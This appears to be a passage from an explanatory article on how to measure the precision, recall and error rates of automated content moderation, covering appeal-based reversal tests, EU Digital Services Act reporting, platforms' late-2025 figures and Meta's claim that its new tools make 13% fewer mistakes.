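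Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to look for violations among the posts the software left up. If one in 1,000 of those posts breaks a rule, estimating that share to within a fifth of its true value requires about 96,000 labels, according to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023). Their annotator labelled about 600 comments an hour, and at that pace the labelling would take 160 hours for a single rule.

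Stratified sampling reduces the number of posts people must label. A classifier first sorts the posts into groups by score. People then label a random sample from each group, and the overall estimate weights each group's result by the group's size. Suppose 900,000 posts have low scores and 0.1% of them are violations, while 100,000 have high scores and 9% are violations. The overall share is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9% = 0.99%. The company can label few posts in groups that are almost entirely innocent and more in mixed groups. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still do the labelling. In a simulation with comments from news sites, the method cut the number of labels from 2,247 to about 940.

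Random sampling stops a company from picking convenient cases, but it doesn't ensure that the experts who review them judge correctly. They work from the company's rulebook and often share its training and tools. If everyone at the company thinks a reclaimed slur is hate speech, the experts will mark the classifier's wrongful removals as correct. Many wrongly removed posts are also borderline, so the estimated error rate depends on the cases experts disagree about most.

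### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%. Suppose also that 5% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 2% of the users whose posts broke a rule. The table compares two sets of appeal reviewers. Generous reviewers grant 60% of justified appeals and 5% of unjustified ones, while strict reviewers grant 30% and 2%.

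| | Generous reviewers | Strict reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Justified appeals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unjustified appeals | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Appeals granted | 3,900 | 1,860 |
| Overturn rate | 17% | 8% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 0.39% | 0.19% |
| Real error rate | 10% | 10% |

The overturn rate is higher than the real error rate in one column and lower in the other, and would match it only by luck. Reversals as a share of all removals are far below the real error rate in both columns. The platform can halve either figure by refusing more appeals, which leaves more people wrongly punished.

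### What reversals can prove

Appeals can show only the minimum number of removals that were wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) builds a test on this idea. All three authors work at Meta. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they haven't tried the test on any company's records.

Each time a company reverses a removal because it was wrong under the company's own rules, it admits one mistake. The total number of wrongful removals is unknown, but it must be at least the number of these reversals, regardless of who appeals. If only confident or well-connected users appeal, the total will be far higher.

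Some reversals aren't real concessions, since a reviewer may restore a post by mistake or out of goodwill. If ε is the share of such reversals, then:

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

Now suppose the company declared beforehand that at most a share b of its D removals would be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues call b the error budget. The company has missed its target if:

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

In their example, a company makes 1,000,000 removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error budget of 3%, or 30,000 mistakes. The reversals alone amount to 4.7% of removals. To meet its target, the company would have to show that at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversed removals (36.2%) were correct in the first place. Few companies would want to argue that they wrongly grant more than a third of successful appeals.

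The company also doesn't have to wait for every appeal. It reaches 30,000 reversals once about 64% of them have arrived. A worse system, with 150,000 reversals in total, would reach 30,000 after only 20% had arrived.

The test depends on several conditions:

- Every counted reversal must concern one of the D removals, and each removal can count only once. YouTube's 2020 figures fail this condition, because some of the videos it reinstated in one quarter came from appeals filed in an earlier one.
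- The second reviewer must apply the same rules and the same standard to the same evidence. If a father gets a photograph restored by attaching a clinic's letter, that reversal doesn't count, because the first decision was made without the letter.
- The company must have set its budget before it saw the results, and the budget must apply to these particular removals. A long-run aspiration isn't enough.

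The condition about evidence excludes many of the mistakes that matter most to users, including those that Meta's new EU appeal form should help correct. It also means that a decision counts as "wrong" here only if it is wrong under the company's own rules.

Agarwal and colleagues expect faulty records to be the most common reason for an apparent breach, and they advise checking the records before blaming the classifier. For example, a company's table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts that engineers restored in bulk after withdrawing a bad classifier. A company that can't match its counts learns that it doesn't know which decisions its published precision describes.

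### A ceiling on recall

Similar reasoning puts an upper limit on recall. When a user reports a post that the software left up, and the company then removes it under the same rules, it has confirmed a miss. With T correct removals and C confirmed misses:

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

Suppose all 1,000,000 removals were correct and users' reports led the company to remove another 140,000 posts. Recall is then at most 87.7%, below the 95% target. Any misses that nobody reported would lower it further. If 47,000 of the removals were wrong, the maximum drops to 87.2%.

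This limit is easier to get wrong than the one on precision, because T has to include all the violations of that kind that the company removes, by whatever route. If a separate system had correctly removed two million more, the limit would be 3,000,000 / 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the company might have met its target.

### Why a clean result proves nothing

A company that stays within its error budget on this test may still be making far more mistakes than it promised. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2%, so the company would stay within a 3% budget however many mistakes it made. Reversals also stay low when users can appeal but few do. In spring 2020, users appealed slightly under 3% of YouTube's removals, so YouTube could have granted every appeal and still stayed within a 3% budget. The example with 47,000 reversals assumes that users appeal much more often.

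A company can also pass the test by refusing appeals or declaring a generous budget. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report a result as "uninformative" when the test could never have found a breach, and to set the cut-off for this in advance. They also point out that the test gives the least protection to groups who rarely appeal.

A random sample of removals should be compared with a fixed precision target rather than being used to set an alarm limit for reversals. Suppose a sample shows that precision is at least 90%, so that at most 100,000 of a million removals were wrong, and an engineer sets an alarm for when reversals exceed 100,000. If precision then falls to 80% and a new sample correctly detects this, the limit rises to 200,000 or more and the alarm doesn't go off. It goes off only if the sample or the records are faulty.

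Dispute bodies can't settle how many reversals are genuine either, because they review appeals that platforms refused, while ε concerns appeals that platforms granted.

### What "accuracy" means in EU law

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires services to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The law doesn't define accuracy. Its everyday meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when violations are rare.

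Wei and colleagues showed this with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments. Its precision was 58%, so over 40% of the comments it removed were not toxic. Its recall was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the toxic comments. Yet its accuracy was nearly 95%, and a filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%.

They argued that the law should mean precision and recall, because a wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression and a miss can expose people to discrimination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since partly done this through a reporting template, which the largest platforms first used for July to December 2025. The platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, separately for each type of system,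 and describe how they calculated the figures. They must also report how many appeals they received and how many decisions they reversed.

The template still doesn't specify how a platform should establish which removals were correct. Agarwal and colleagues identify three approaches that the wording allows. A platform can re-check a random sample, which costs money but produces a figure that can be tested against reversals. It can describe its accuracy in words, which gives outsiders nothing to test. Or it can count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate, which produces a figure that can't be tested against reversals because it is calculated from them. Under the third approach, the platform with generous reviewers in the table above would report 99.6% accuracy, although one removal in ten was wrong, and switching to strict reviewers would raise the figure to 99.8%.

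EU law also doesn't require a target. A platform that reports 80% precision has disclosed a poor result but hasn't broken a promise, so there is no target to compare R with in the reversal test. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target in advance for each defined set of decisions. They acknowledge that companies would have reason to choose easy targets, and suggest requiring companies to publish the targets they use internally. Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether the published targets were the internal ones.

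### What platforms reported for late 2025

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that eight large platforms made with the new template. Most platforms reported nearly perfect scores, but the scores don't all measure the same thing. If a platform's three figures come from the same set of test posts, they also determine what share of those posts were violations:

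share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The numerator is mistakes per test post, and the denominator is mistakes per violation. The last column of the table shows the result of this formula for the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
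| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

TikTok's published recall is far higher than Facebook's, but almost all of TikTok's test posts seem to have been violations, as one would expect if TikTok tested its software mainly on posts it had already flagged. Recall on such a set leaves out the violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's test posts seem closer to what people ordinarily publish, so its 52% recall may be more informative.

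YouTube's figures mean that its software caught about one violation in 670. Software that never removed anything would have had the same accuracy, 98.9%. Since YouTube's software removes videos in very large numbers, the tiny recall probably reflects how the company defined the calculation more than how well the software works.

Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least about 89%, which is higher than Snapchat reported. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems or countries.

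Even one company's precision figures can differ widely. Instagram's 97% comes from a DSA report on automated moderation. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put Instagram's precision at just above 87%, a figure that covers most of its enforcement worldwide. Both could be correct, but a reader who saw only one would think that either 3% or nearly 13% of removals were mistakes, depending on which it was.

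The figures by language might have shown whether classifiers do worse in smaller languages, but they are incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### When the counts do not match

A reversal test also needs a reliable count of decisions. The DSA produces two counts, in the platforms' reports and in the Commission's database of statements of reasons. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules, excluding ads, while the database contained 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated.

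Some of these problems are older than the template. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) examines Instagram's first four DSA reports. In the first, Instagram reported 76.3 million removals, but the categories it listed added up to only 4.9 million. The other 71.4 million appeared only in the overall total, which included unspecified "other violations". Much of this may have been spam, which Instagram first listed separately in its second report.

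The mismatch in the number of closed accounts is harder to explain. Instagram's third report listed 18 million terminations, while the database listed 12.6 million. For the fourth reporting period, the report had the lower figure, 18.5 million against 23.7 million in the database. Sekwenz and colleagues note that Instagram wrote of "terminations" in its reports and "restrictions" in the database, so the two counts may cover different penalties. They also cite an Ernst & Young audit, which found that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the two counts.

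The companies also label errors differently. Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, and TikTok an "error rate" of 1.4%. An overturn rate depends on appeals and an error rate may not, so these figures don't establish that Instagram's software was six times as bad.

None of these mismatches proves that a platform wrongly removed a post or closed an account. But if two official counts of the same company's bans differ by five million, outsiders don't know what total to use when calculating the share that were reversed. The 2025 paper *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* found that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics.

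### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

In July 2026, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, The Next Web reported. The claim may well be true, but it would fit very different results for users.

If 5% of the staff's removals are wrong, a 13% improvement lowers the error rate to 4.35%, and if 20% are wrong, only to 17.4%.

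Meta's error rate also depends on what it counts as a mistake. Suppose staff and software both review a set of posts containing 1,000 violations, and Meta counts missed violations and wrongful removals as mistakes.

| | Staff | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 |
| Innocent posts removed | 100 | 141 |
| All mistakes | 300 | 261 |

The tools catch 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes, but whether they remove fewer innocent posts depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. If missed violations count too, the tools would remove 141 innocent posts instead of 100. If only wrongful removals count, they would remove 87, which would benefit both the users who see violating posts and those whose innocent posts are removed.

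The comparison could also be unfair to the staff. Human reviewers often get the cases that software found uncertain, so they may make more mistakes because their work is harder. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes in total. If the tools make over 15% more decisions than the staff did, a 13% lower error rate still produces more mistakes.

To let outsiders check the claim, Meta would have to publish:

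- **The raw counts.** These are the violations caught, violations missed, innocent posts removed and innocent posts left up, for staff and for the tools.
- **The test posts.** Readers need to know when and how Meta chose them, whether staff and software judged the same ones, and whether they came from all posts or only from flagged ones.
- **The answer key.** Meta should say who decided which answers were right, whether those people could see either verdict, and how often they disagreed with each other.
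- **The margin of error.** If 10% of the staff's removals are wrong, Meta would need separate samples of nearly 8,000 removals from staff and from the tools to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8.7%.
- **Results by rule, language and penalty.** Decisions to disable accounts need figures of their own.
- **Records from live use.** These include a target set in advance, the number of removals, how many of them users could appeal, how many Meta reversed, and how many misses it confirmed after users' reports.

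Most of this information would give abusers little help, since it includes no thresholds or word lists. Meta must already have some of it, because working out that software makes 13% fewer mistakes than people requires counting the people's mistakes.
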